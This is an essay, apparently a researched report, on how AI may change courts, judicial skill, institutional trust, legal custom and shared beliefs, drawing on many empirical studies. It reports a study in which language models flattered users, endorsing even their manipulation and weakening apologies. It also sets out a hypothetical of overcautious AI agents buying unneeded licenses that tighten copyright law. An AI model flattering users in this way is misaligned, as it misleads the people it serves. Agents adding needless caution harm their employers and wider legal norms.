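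Automation could also give judges more time for difficult cases. If AI halved the work on the imaginary judge's 350 routine cases, those would take 700 hours, leaving 1,100 hours, enough to decide 45 new questions, compared with 30 at the start. But the gain depends on someone noticing which cases raise a new question. A claim that looks like 50 earlier ones might contain a fact that should change the rule, and a program that summarizes the claim in a paragraph might leave that fact out.

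### A court that decides as before

In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Joseph Blass argues that replacing judges with automation would change the legal system even if the automated part made exactly the decisions the judges would have made, because people would use the system differently. He borrows the idea of behavioral equivalence from computer science. Two systems are equivalent to an observer who can't tell their behavior apart, but another observer may be able to. Whether a parent or a dishwasher washed a glass makes no difference to the child who takes it from the cupboard, but it does to the parent.

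Blass uses earlier legal reforms to show why this matters. In 1984, Congress tried to make criminal sentences more uniform by limiting judges' discretion. The reform also changed the choices of prosecutors and defendants, and most defendants came to accept plea deals rather than face the prescribed sentences at trial. Similarly, when legislatures capped payments for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases, lawyers found new ways to calculate economic losses, and awards for those losses rose.

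An automated court could have a similar effect on who sues. People might be able to ask a program how it would rule before they decide whether to file, which they can't do with a human judge. Gandall and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would tell people in advance whether an action was legal and then rule the same way if they took it. People who expected to lose would mostly not sue, and people who expected to win could demand a settlement. Others might rewrite a claim dozens of times until the program accepted it. The court would decide any given case as before, but it would receive different cases, and probably fewer that tested an unclear rule.

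### Filings so far

For now, the pressure toward more disputes is clearly stronger, at least in US federal courts. Shah and Levy put total civil filings in 2025 about 14% above their earlier average, with self-represented cases accounting for 59% of the growth. Cohen-Sasson found an increase of only 2.9%. His figure is probably lower mainly because he averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, including the early months when few people used it for lawsuits, whereas Shah and Levy's figure covers only 2025.

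If prediction tools and AI arbitration were already drawing many disputes away from courts, cases with lawyers should have fallen the most, since businesses are the most likely customers for both. Cohen-Sasson found that these cases fell by 3.2%, but some of the decline began before ChatGPT, and civil rights cases with lawyers increased. These figures count lawsuits, but the stock of precedents depends on how many of those lawsuits end in a reasoned decision on an unsettled question. A rise in complaints that judges quickly dismiss would add few precedents.

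The balance could also shift quickly. Self-represented lawsuits increase one person at a time, but a large bank or online marketplace could send millions of future disputes to an AI arbitrator by changing a paragraph in its terms of service.

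## Does relying on AI weaken human judgment and the institutions built on it?

Disputes that stay in court may still reach a judge who uses AI. She might ask a chatbot to find precedents, summarize a long claim or draft an opinion, and then sign the decision herself. The court would keep all its formal authority, but it could still weaken if judges slowly lost the ability to decide unaided, gave each case less thought, or issued decisions that people respected less.

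The law professors Hartzog and Silbey make the broadest version of this argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They think AI wears institutions down even when it works as designed and nobody means any harm.

### Expertise, decisions and isolation

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as law, medicine or journalism. Courts, hospitals and newspapers are organizations that put those norms into practice. An institution has a purpose, a hierarchy of roles, and expertise that older members pass on to younger ones. It lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its mission and competence, and that belief comes mostly from their dealings with one another. They also revise its rules gradually, by arguing with one another over how to apply them.

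Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to do three kinds of damage, one of which is to erode expertise, because people who hand over a task stop practicing it and stop teaching it to their successors. They think this happens whether or not the AI is accurate. If it is usually right, the staff become less skilled and the organization values them less, and if it is often wrong, they spend their time finding and fixing its mistakes.

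AI would also remove the moments in a decision when somebody has to stop and think or might object. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient learns that she owes more money but probably not why. Whoever designed the software had already chosen which bills to reject, and probably knew more about code than about medicine. Hartzog and Silbey add that software never risks anything by dissenting. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error.

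Finally, AI would isolate people. Staff who consult a chatbot have fewer reasons to consult each other, and they get less practice handling disagreement if the chatbot flatters them. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received sloppy AI-generated work from colleagues. About half came to see the sender as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions", a phrase they kept in the abstract of their June 2026 revision. They know that other scholars have proposed safeguards, such as making a named person accountable for each decision and letting staff check that the system works, but they expect people under pressure to save time and money to cut corners. That prediction is easier to defend than the claim that AI would do damage even in its best uses. A single court that used AI for decades and stayed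 healthy would refute the stronger claim, but it would not show how most courts would fare.

### What to compare an AI-assisted court with

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that the argument has no clear baseline. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI-assisted institutions with institutions as they ought to be. Real courts are often slow and expensive, and AI might fix some of what is wrong with them. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot's imperfect advice is usually no advice. (Perlman discloses that the AI model Claude helped him draft the text, though he says that nearly all the points are his own.)

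Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the online journal Jotwell, sees a disagreement about how to treat risk. Perlman would weigh the harms and benefits of each use of AI separately, while Hartzog and Silbey in effect treat the possible loss as so large and so hard to reverse that it justifies precaution. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile for some time, and Horwitz suspects that people had stopped respecting institutional roles and rules well before chatbots arrived. In that case, AI would be speeding up a decline that had other causes, and a fair estimate of its effect would have to account for the decline that would have happened anyway.

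The largest experiment on AI in working courts supports Perlman so far. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it. JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. A second group received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the course.

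Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Litigants did not appeal a larger share of the decisions. Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training, and the comparison showed some improvement among judges in the first group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

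The result on resolved cases is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests, because it compares districts rather than individual judges and uses only one year of data after the training. The appeals went to other judges in the same courts, and it may take years to learn whether higher courts would reverse more of the decisions.

In a survey roughly three months after the courses, about 55% of the third group said they frequently used generative AI, although none had access to JudgeGPT. This matters for the choice of baseline, because if a court system refuses to supply a chatbot, its judges may use a consumer one without training.

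Pakistan is also a favorable place to introduce AI. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial judges get little help with research or drafting, so JudgeGPT often did work that nobody else was available to do. A US federal judge already has law clerks, usually young lawyers who research and draft for a year or two before moving on. Replacing them with a chatbot would save some salaries, but it would also end the training that clerks get from the job.

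That loss would take a long time to show. Suppose a court system trains ten clerks a year and each then works for 40 years, so 400 former clerks are practicing law or judging at any time. If the system halves the number it trains each year, 350 former clerks will still be working after ten years. An experiment lasting a year or two would measure the savings but miss nearly all of the loss. Perlman could therefore be right about courts today even if Hartzog and Silbey turn out to be right about the same courts by 2060.

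### Do professionals lose skills they hand over?

Hartzog and Silbey base their claim that AI weakens people's skills on a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used it. But people can put in less effort without becoming less able. A better test would measure how well they do after the AI is taken away.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors found fewer precancerous growths on their own after they began using AI. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before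 and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. But the study wasn't a randomized trial, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop.

The evidence from pilots is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 airline pilots with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane fairly well, even though they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Pilots who followed the flight more closely while the automation was on seemed to retain these mental skills better.

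People who are still learning may be at greater risk than experts. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students AI help with math practice. On a later exam without AI, students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A young lawyer who learns to write opinions by editing a chatbot's drafts is in a similar position to the students who used the ordinary chatbot.

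These results apply only partly to judging. The Polish doctors had been using software that helped them with their central task, finding growths, throughout each examination. Most judges don't use AI that heavily. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of 112 US federal judges surveyed used some AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so daily. At that rate of use, a judge still gets plenty of practice at deciding unaided. Fewer than a quarter of the judges who received the survey answered it, though, so the true figures could be rather different.

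Heavier use would be more concerning, and a decline in skill would be harder to detect in judges than in doctors. A clinic can track how often its doctors find growths, so it can notice a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. Courts have no comparable measure of correct decisions. If judges became a fifth worse at seeing why an unusual case deserved an exception, they would grant fewer exceptions, which would be hard to distinguish from a year with few unusual cases.

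The Pakistani experiment doesn't settle the question, because the opinions and case counts came from judges who still had JudgeGPT. Researchers could settle it with a simple extension, in which they switch the tool off for a month, give the same invented case to judges who had used it and judges who had not, and ask experienced lawyers to grade the decisions without knowing who wrote them.

### Judges who decide first and get reasons afterwards

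A judge who keeps all her skill might still use less of it on each case. Liu and Li studied a court in Shenzhen, China, that used a language model to help write its opinions (*How do judges use large language models?*, 2025). The judge reached a decision, the model then wrote reasons to support it, and the judge revised those reasons into a final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges will remain answerable for the outcome.

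Having a model write the reasons for a judge's decisions may be unsafe, even though she still makes every decision. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that she can't justify the result she had in mind, and changes it. Liu and Li suggest that a model that supplies reasons for whatever she has already decided may strengthen her first belief, along with any error or bias in it.

Suppose a judge's first impression is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and writing her own reasons makes her notice half of those mistakes. She ends up with 10 wrong decisions. If a model instead gives her a fluent draft that supports her first impression, and she notices only a quarter of the mistakes, she ends up with 15, even though the model never overruled her and its reasoning might all be legally respectable.

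Liu and Li tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and report "mixed evidence", so the mechanism is plausible but unproven. Its strength probably depends on how much time judges spend on revision, and Shenzhen's judges don't have much. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports, citing the city's Intermediate People's Court, that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That is about three cases per working day, up from two. Judges may have saved the time on typing and searching, which would be harmless, or on reconsidering their first impressions. The court's figures don't show which, and the court plans to extend the system to dozens more cities.

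*Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that about a fifth of judges' prompts involved substantial delegation, such as asking for the best decision or for an opinion written with little input from the judge. Judges who received the targeted lectures sent an average of about 212 prompts each over roughly 40 weeks. If that share applied to them, they each delegated about 42 times on average. Judges in the experiment decided an average of 115 cases a month before it began, so that is about one such request for every 25 cases.

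That estimate leaves out whatever the judges asked other chatbots, and the requests may have clustered in difficult cases, where a judge's own thinking matters most. The training, which consisted of six evening lectures, did reduce inappropriate delegation and shifted judges toward tasks such as improving text they had already written. Hartzog and Silbey, however, think it is unreasonable to expect people to go on forever resisting the temptation to delegate.

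American judges report delegating even less. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, which covers the same survey of 112 judges, lists legal research as their most common use of AI. Fewer than 5% of those who use AI mainly use it to inform or make decisions, though judges might be reluctant to admit to that use.

### Judges who overrode risk scores

Risk-assessment algorithms are an older technology with a longer record. Many American courts use them to give judges an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Critics feared that judges would defer to the estimate because it looked scientific.

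Judges often did not defer to risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider the scores when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, and that even these changes mostly faded within a few years as judges returned to their old habits.

When judges override an algorithm, that is good evidence against automatic deference, but it doesn't show that they are exercising good judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Overriding may still help a court stay in the habit of deciding independently, though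 the mistakes harm defendants.

The risk-score studies are also limited evidence about language models, because a risk score can contradict the judge. If she thinks a man is safe to release and he is scored "high risk", she knows there is a conflict and has to choose. In the Shenzhen arrangement, the model is designed to produce drafts that match her view, so she has nothing to override. A judge who readily rejects advice she disagrees with could still be careless in checking a draft that supports her conclusion.

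### Flattery and apologies

A similar problem arises outside the courts, where informal norms depend on people accepting that they have done wrong. Someone who has treated a friend badly usually hears about it from the friend or from others who know them both. If he asks a chatbot first, he may hear that he was right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. It also compared the effects of flattering and non-flattering AI responses in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship,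 for example by apologizing. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

This supports Hartzog and Silbey's claim about isolation better than the evidence they cite. H. L. A. Hart thought that having a rule at all requires people to accept criticism as justified, and a person who won't apologize has stopped doing so. Since users prefer the flattering version, companies have a commercial reason to supply it.

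The result has two limitations. The researchers measured what people intended to do just after a conversation, and some participants may have calmed down and apologized a week later. The experiment also compared one kind of AI with another, so the harm came from how the chatbot was designed to respond, whereas Hartzog and Silbey describe isolation as an inevitable result of widespread AI use. A chatbot that told the same man to apologize might help his friendships, especially if he had nobody else to ask.

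### Do people respect a decision less when AI had a part in it?

A court's decision also needs the respect of people who had no part in making it. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who gives a man convicted of fraud a much longer sentence than the prosecutor asked for, and explains that her AI system calculated the optimal length in a way nobody can describe. The man would have good reason to call the sentence arbitrary, because he can't check the reasoning or tell whether a similar defendant would get the same sentence.

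Ordinary people share some of this unease. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which people rated legal proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. But the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand, and in some comparisons an AI judge that did these things seemed no less fair than a human judge who did not. People seemed to doubt the AI mainly because they expected it to be less accurate and less thorough, so their opinion could change if that expectation did.

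Small differences in respect for judgments could matter where a court relies on other people to enforce them. The seller in the earlier example gains 10 by ignoring a court judgment and loses 0.2 for each of his 100 trading partners who then refuses to deal with him. Suppose 60 of them would refuse if a human judge had decided the case. He would lose 12, so he would pay. If a fifth of those 60 thought a judgment drafted by AI wasn't worth losing business over, only 48 would refuse. He would then lose 9.6 and could profit by ignoring the court.

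Nobody has shown that respect would fall by a fifth. The experiments asked about an AI judge, whereas most courts now have human judges who use AI for part of the work. Pakistani litigants did not appeal more often, perhaps because they respected the decisions as much as before, or perhaps because they didn't know about the chatbot. If they didn't know, the court's authority would partly depend on their not finding out, which is awkward for an institution that is supposed to give public reasons. A court that disclosed its use of AI from the start might lose a little respect at once but avoid losing more in a scandal.

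### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Relying on AI could weaken institutions even if individual judges lose no skill or attention. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures stay roughly responsive to people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. As AI does more of this work, they argue, institutions will need people less and so have less reason to serve them. Competition will push each organization to replace people even if nobody wants the overall result, and people who have lost economic influence will find it harder to use their votes to regain it.

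A government that wants to ignore a court ruling currently needs police officers, clerks and lower-level officials to ignore it too. Some may refuse, as Basu's account of law suggests. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, the government would need to persuade fewer people. Court rulings might then no longer bind the people who most needed restraining, even if judges were as skilled and careful as ever.

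The argument is hard to test because no country has replaced people with AI to the degree it describes, but some evidence would still count for or against it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, courts and agencies that automate most of their staff should become slower to answer complaints from people whose work and taxes the state no longer needs, even where those people can still vote. Governments should also get away with defying court orders more often where they need fewer officials to do it.

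This argument would be weaker if automated agencies stayed just as responsive wherever elections and independent courts survived. Retired people are a small piece of evidence that they would. They do little paid work and few of them serve as soldiers or officials, yet democratic governments usually treat them well, apparently because they vote. But governments may also treat them well because their working relatives vote and care what happens to them, and because the politicians who protect their pensions expect to grow old themselves.

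## Can an AI system's reading of a rule change the rule?

Judges who keep their skill and independence still need evidence about how other people behave, because many legal standards refer to that behavior. A driver is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person would. Malpractice law relies heavily on what doctors customarily do. Judges often give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, which depends on how people use those words. When an AI agent looks up such a standard and obeys it, its own conduct may become part of the evidence for what the standard requires.

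Suppose drivers on a busy road usually leave a two-second gap behind the car in front, and juries regard that as normal. Then self-driving cars that leave four seconds replace nine in ten drivers. Someone who still leaves two seconds now looks like a tailgater, and a jury may find her careless after an accident. The cars' developers only wanted to be sure of complying with the rule, but they have made it stricter for everyone else.

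The law doesn't have to follow common practice. In a 1932 case about tugboats, the judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". A court can therefore find that a whole industry takes too little care, and could presumably find that it takes more than the law requires. But judges need a reason to depart from what nearly everyone does, and two lines of research from before modern AI suggest that judges often don't look for one.

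### How unnecessary licenses become necessary

*Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) describes how this happens in US copyright law. People may use part of a copyrighted work without permission if the use is fair, but the test for fairness is vague. Gibson, a law professor, imagines a filmmaker interviewing a former factory worker on a street in Cleveland. The man sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song while holding a copy of *Newsweek*, and the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame is visible behind him. The filmmaker may not need permission for the song, the magazine cover or the building. But a court could halt her film while deciding, and if she loses, she may owe far more than a license would have cost. Her insurer and distributors also want to avoid any lawsuit, even one she would win, so she buys the licenses.

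Her purchase affects other people because of how courts decide what is fair use. The most important factor is the effect on the market for the original work. This test is circular, since a music publisher loses a fee only if it had a right to charge one. Courts try to avoid the circularity by counting only markets that already exist or are likely to develop, so other people's licenses become evidence that a market exists.

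Gibson illustrates the result with hypothetical odds. In the first year, a user has an 80% chance of winning a fair use case but buys a license to avoid the 20% risk of losing. Others do the same, and by the third year there is an active market in licenses for that use. In the fourth year, the chance of winning is down to 20%, although no legislature or court has changed the law. Similar uses that were once completely safe now carry some risk, so people start buying licenses for those too. Gibson calls this doctrinal feedback.

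People who refuse to pay for licenses do little to stop licensing from spreading. They tend to work on small projects and keep quiet about what they have used, while copyright owners have good reason to advertise the licenses they sell. Publishers had persuaded many copy shops to pay fees for copying university course packets, but one shop refused. In a case that ended in 1996, the publishers used the licensing market they had built with the other shops to win a ruling against it.

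In *Rights Accretion Redux* (2020), Gibson decided that he had overemphasized fear of risk, because lawsuits are so expensive that even someone indifferent to risk would often buy the license. Other scholars had argued that fair use is fairly predictable once one sorts the cases by type. One found that individual defendants who had copied only part of a work and used it for a new purpose had an 87% chance of winning. Gibson replied that published cases are a biased sample, and that he advises his consulting clients to buy licenses even when he is fairly confident they would win in court.

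### A hundred firms and one chart

AI agents could make this kind of feedback faster and more complete. Suppose 100 firms each want to put a chart from a trade journal in a sales presentation, and nobody knows whether that requires a license. Forty buy one, and the other 60 think it unnecessary or never consider the question. If the journal sues one of the 60, it can show the court 40 licenses, and the firm can reply that most of its competitors didn't buy a license.

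Now 92 of the firms leave the decision to AI agents whose developers trained them to be cautious about copyright, and all 92 agents buy a license. Of the eight firms where people still decide, three buy one and five don't. If the journal sues one of those five, it can show the court 95 licenses, and the firm can point to only four others that didn't buy one. Nobody has changed their mind about what copyright law requires, but the evidence of custom has gone from divided to nearly unanimous.

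A real court would see even less of the disagreement, because unlicensed users keep quiet. If one in ten of them is discovered, the court would hear of about six others besides the defendant before the agents arrived, and probably none afterwards.

The agents could behave this way without being especially timid. Suppose a license costs $1,000, and a firm that goes without one has a 10% chance of being sued. A lawsuit costs $20,000 in legal fees, win or lose, and the firm has a 20% chance of losing and paying another $30,000. Going without a license then costs $2,600 on average, so an agent that only wanted to minimize its employer's costs would buy one. Legal fees account for $2,000 of that, so the agent would buy the license even if it were certain of winning. Better predictions of what courts will decide therefore wouldn't stop the feedback. A court would also learn almost nothing from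 the purchase about whether the law requires a license.

Gibson wrote about people and companies, so the part of this example that involves AI is an inference. The figure of 95 is an assumption. AI agents that look after their employers' money would have the same reasons to pay as his filmmaker, but some employers would tell their agents to risk going without a license. Judges also might not give a license bought by software the same weight as one bought by a person.

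### Employers' procedures as proof of compliance

Employment law offers a better-measured example. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes banned discrimination without explicitly requiring employers to adopt any particular procedures. Employers unsure how to comply created antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices, many of which did little for the people they were supposed to protect. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of such measures that an employer had not discriminated.

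*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes an example from 2000, in which a woman claimed that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, in her case the alleged harasser, and didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The judge acknowledged the reporting problem but ruled for the company, on the grounds that "any reasonable policy will do".

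Judges don't always reason this way. In a 1986 case, a power company said that its rule against employing relatives prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband also worked there. The court looked at how the company had used the rule and decided in the woman's favor. It found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her wouldn't have broken it in any case.

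Using the same sample of opinions, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a procedure without examining it. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who were otherwise more favorable to employees. The analysis controlled for many features of each case, but it can't fully show that the lack of scrutiny caused employees' losses, because a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may not bother to examine the employer's policy.

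The law came to demand more of copyright users after they did more than it required, but it came to demand less of employers, who often did things that only looked like compliance. AI agents could contribute to either result. An agent asked to write a harassment policy would probably produce one similar to those that other employers use and courts have accepted. If thousands of employers adopted nearly identical policies, judges might be even more willing to treat having one as proof of good faith, whether or not anyone at the company read the complaints. This is also an inference, since the sample of judicial opinions ends in 1999.

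### A trampoline and two chatbots

An AI system's reading of a word can reach the law more directly when a judge asks for it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a US appeals court considered whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" also covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom spent hours on the question and got little help from dictionaries, so he asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard. Their answers did not affect the outcome, but in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, he suggested that judges who look for ordinary meaning should consider whether language models could help, partly because the models learn from ordinary language. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he collected multiple answers from several models and looked for a "common core" among them.

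Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, repeated the *Snell* exercise about a year after the court published its decision. Google had replaced Bard with a newer model, Gemini, three months before the decision. Newsom mentioned the replacement but reported only Bard's answers. Gemini's answers to his questions leaned a different way from Bard's and were worded differently. People's use of "landscaping" can hardly have changed much in that time, so the difference probably came from the models.

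They partly blame the chat window, which shows one answer at a time and makes it tedious to collect and save many. They recommend an open-source program that puts a question to several models as many times as the user likes and records the answers. This would help a judge notice when the answers vary. They acknowledge that a consistent answer could still be wrong about how people talk.

They also suspect that judges will turn to language models most often in hard cases, as Newsom did, which may be where the models are most likely to fail. If they are right, AI could influence the law much more than its overall use would suggest. According to a figure they cite, about 86% of federal appeals court decisions go unpublished, and unpublished decisions generally don't bind later courts. If judges asked a chatbot about a disputed word in 5% of unpublished cases and 50% of published ones, chatbots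 would play a part in about 11% of all decisions but in half of those that set precedents.

Once a published opinion settles whether a trampoline is landscaping, insurers can rely on it when they write policies, and lawyers can cite it. Later models may then learn from the opinion, the policies and the lawyers' briefs. If another judge asks a model about the word, the answer would partly reflect an earlier model's answer to an earlier judge. Judges have already taken the first steps. In a 2025 District of Columbia case, a dissenting judge included ChatGPT's answers and cited Newsom's opinion in *Snell*. It is an inference that such opinions will affect later models' answers, and a single opinion might have little effect among everything else that a model reads. Someone could try to increase the effect on purpose, and Newsom himself listed the danger that lawyers or litigants might try to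 manipulate the models.

### Asking a model what people find reasonable

Judges could also ask models about conduct. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, proposes using language models to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, which judges often decide by intuition. In one case, Pepsi ran a television ad, aimed at teenagers, that showed a fighter jet as a prize for 7,000,000 Pepsi points. A student collected the points and asked for the jet. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the ad as an offer, but nobody had tested whether that was true. Surveys could test such claims, but one estimate put the price of a US government survey at $65,000. A model could give judges a cheap check on their intuitions and show people with little money how others might receive their arguments. Arbel does not think the model should replace the judge.

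To test the idea, Arbel gave the same story to a model in thousands of separate sessions, changing one detail at a time, such as whether a precaution was common or rare. He compared the answers with those of people who had read the same stories. The better models generally responded to the same details as people did, but often weighted them differently.

Laypeople judging negligence care more about common practice than about costs and benefits. So if self-driving cars made a longer gap common, they could affect jurors' verdicts even without a legal rule requiring jurors to consider custom. This assumes that jurors would count precautions taken by machines, which the experiments didn't test. If an AI model gave common practice even more weight than people do, a judge who relied on it would raise the standard of care faster than a jury would. Courts could limit this drift by regularly checking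 the model against new surveys of people. But the surveys would also reflect any change in people's views caused by what the machines do, which mathematical models of belief feedback suggest is possible.

### What can interrupt the feedback

Before a court treats a practice as evidence of what the law requires, it can ask why people adopted it. Gibson proposed that judges in copyright cases look more closely at why users bought licenses, as judges in patent cases already tend to do. AI agents could make this easier if they kept records of their reasons. A judge who learned that 92 purchases all resulted from one developer's training decision could count them as one opinion about the law instead of 92. In 2006, a federal appeals court also limited how much licenses can count, holding that copyright owners can't prevent fair uses such as parody and news reporting merely by selling licenses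 for them.

If the judge in the chart case ignores the agents, she still has too little evidence, because only eight firms are left. Even if people in general would buy a license just 40% of the time, there is about a one-in-six chance that most of any eight firms would have bought one, so she could mistake a minority practice for a custom.

Legislators could settle the matter with a clear rule, such as one letting anyone reproduce a single chart if they name its source. Gibson worried that well-organized industries would influence such rules. Journals that earn fees from thousands of firms have more reason to lobby than a firm that would save $1,000.

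Excessive caution might also provoke a challenge, though perhaps too late for it to succeed. Copyright owners who can count on selling licenses will be tempted to raise the price, and in the example a firm does better without a license once the price exceeds $2,600. But Gibson points out that an owner could sell licenses cheaply until a market exists and raise the price afterwards, when a fair use claim is no longer plausible. If the chance of losing in court rises from 20% to 80%, going without a license costs $4,400 on average. The journal could then charge almost that much before a cost-minimizing agent refused to pay, and a firm that went to court at that point would probably lose.

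Users can also agree among themselves to stop buying licenses they don't need. Gibson originally thought this was hopeless, and was happy to be wrong. In 2005, documentary filmmakers published a detailed statement of what they considered fair use and persuaded insurers to accept it. Journalists, research libraries and other groups later got similar codes. AI agents could adopt such a code much faster than people did. If the 92 agents came from two or three developers, a software update could stop most of the purchases within days, and the journal would lose most of its new evidence. But those developers would then largely decide how much fair use the firms could claim in practice, and a developer that feared being sued itself might leave the agents cautious.

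## Can AI systems shift the moral opinions and social norms they learn from?

Moral opinions and customs mostly change as people notice what others think and adjust their own views, without the stated reasons a court usually gives when it changes a rule. AI systems learn these opinions from what people write, and people increasingly ask AI systems for advice. An AI system could therefore learn an opinion from people and strengthen it through its advice, and the strengthened opinion could enter the data that trains the next system. If that system deferred to human norms, it would be deferring partly to the influence of earlier systems.

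### How people come to count the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, μ, such as how much sleep employees lose to work messages sent at night. In each period, each person receives one new piece of evidence, equal to μ plus a random error.

A person's private belief is the average of the evidence she has received herself. Her confidence in it (its precision, in statistical terms) grows by the same amount each period. She also learns the AI system's belief and combines it with her own, giving more weight to whichever comes with more confidence. Qiu and colleagues call the result her aggregate belief. The AI system never sees users' private beliefs, so it learns from their aggregate beliefs.

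The trust matrix is a table of numbers that sets how much weight each member gives to each other member's belief. A listener with a trust of 1 in a speaker takes the speaker's confidence at face value, while a listener with a trust of 0.1 counts it as a tenth of what the speaker claims. In the main example, the AI system has a trust of λ₁ in each person, each person has a trust of λ₂ in the AI system, and the people don't talk to one another. The group's N members are the AI system and N − 1 people.

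Each person treats the AI system's belief as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the system. She therefore mistakes her own view for confirmation and becomes more confident. The system then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone.

Suppose 100 people each start with 1 unit of confidence, the AI system's trust in each person is 0.2, and each person's trust in the AI system is 0.1. The AI system gains 20 units from them and passes 2 units back to each. Each person now has 3 units, so the original evidence counts three times as much, although nobody has learned anything new. After ten round trips, it counts about 2,000 times as much. New evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate, so it can't outweigh the early evidence, and the group settles on roughly what the earliest evidence suggested.

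If the AI system's trust is 0.1 and the users' trust is 0.05, only half a unit comes back on the first trip, a quarter on the second, and so on. These amounts never add up to more than 1 extra unit, so new evidence eventually outweighs them and the group approaches the truth. If trust is 0.1 in both directions, exactly 1 unit comes back each time. The group still approaches the truth but becomes far more confident than its evidence justifies. In general, lock-in occurs when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. This product is 2 in the first case, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third.

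Qiu and colleagues state their theorem using the symbol for the private belief. This seems to be a slip, because the proof in their appendix concerns the aggregate belief. A private belief averages more and more evidence, so it approaches the truth no matter how much anyone trusts the AI system. Each person in a locked-in group would therefore have enough evidence of their own to find the truth, but would give it almost no weight.

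### How easily a group would lock in

An AI system with many users could meet the condition with very little trust in each of them. If 100 million people each had a trust of 0.1 in it, the group would lock in once the system's trust in each of them exceeded one ten-millionth. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If an AI system with 100 users averaged their views, it would have a trust of 0.01 in each. The product would then equal λ₂, so the group would lock in only if people trusted the system more than themselves.

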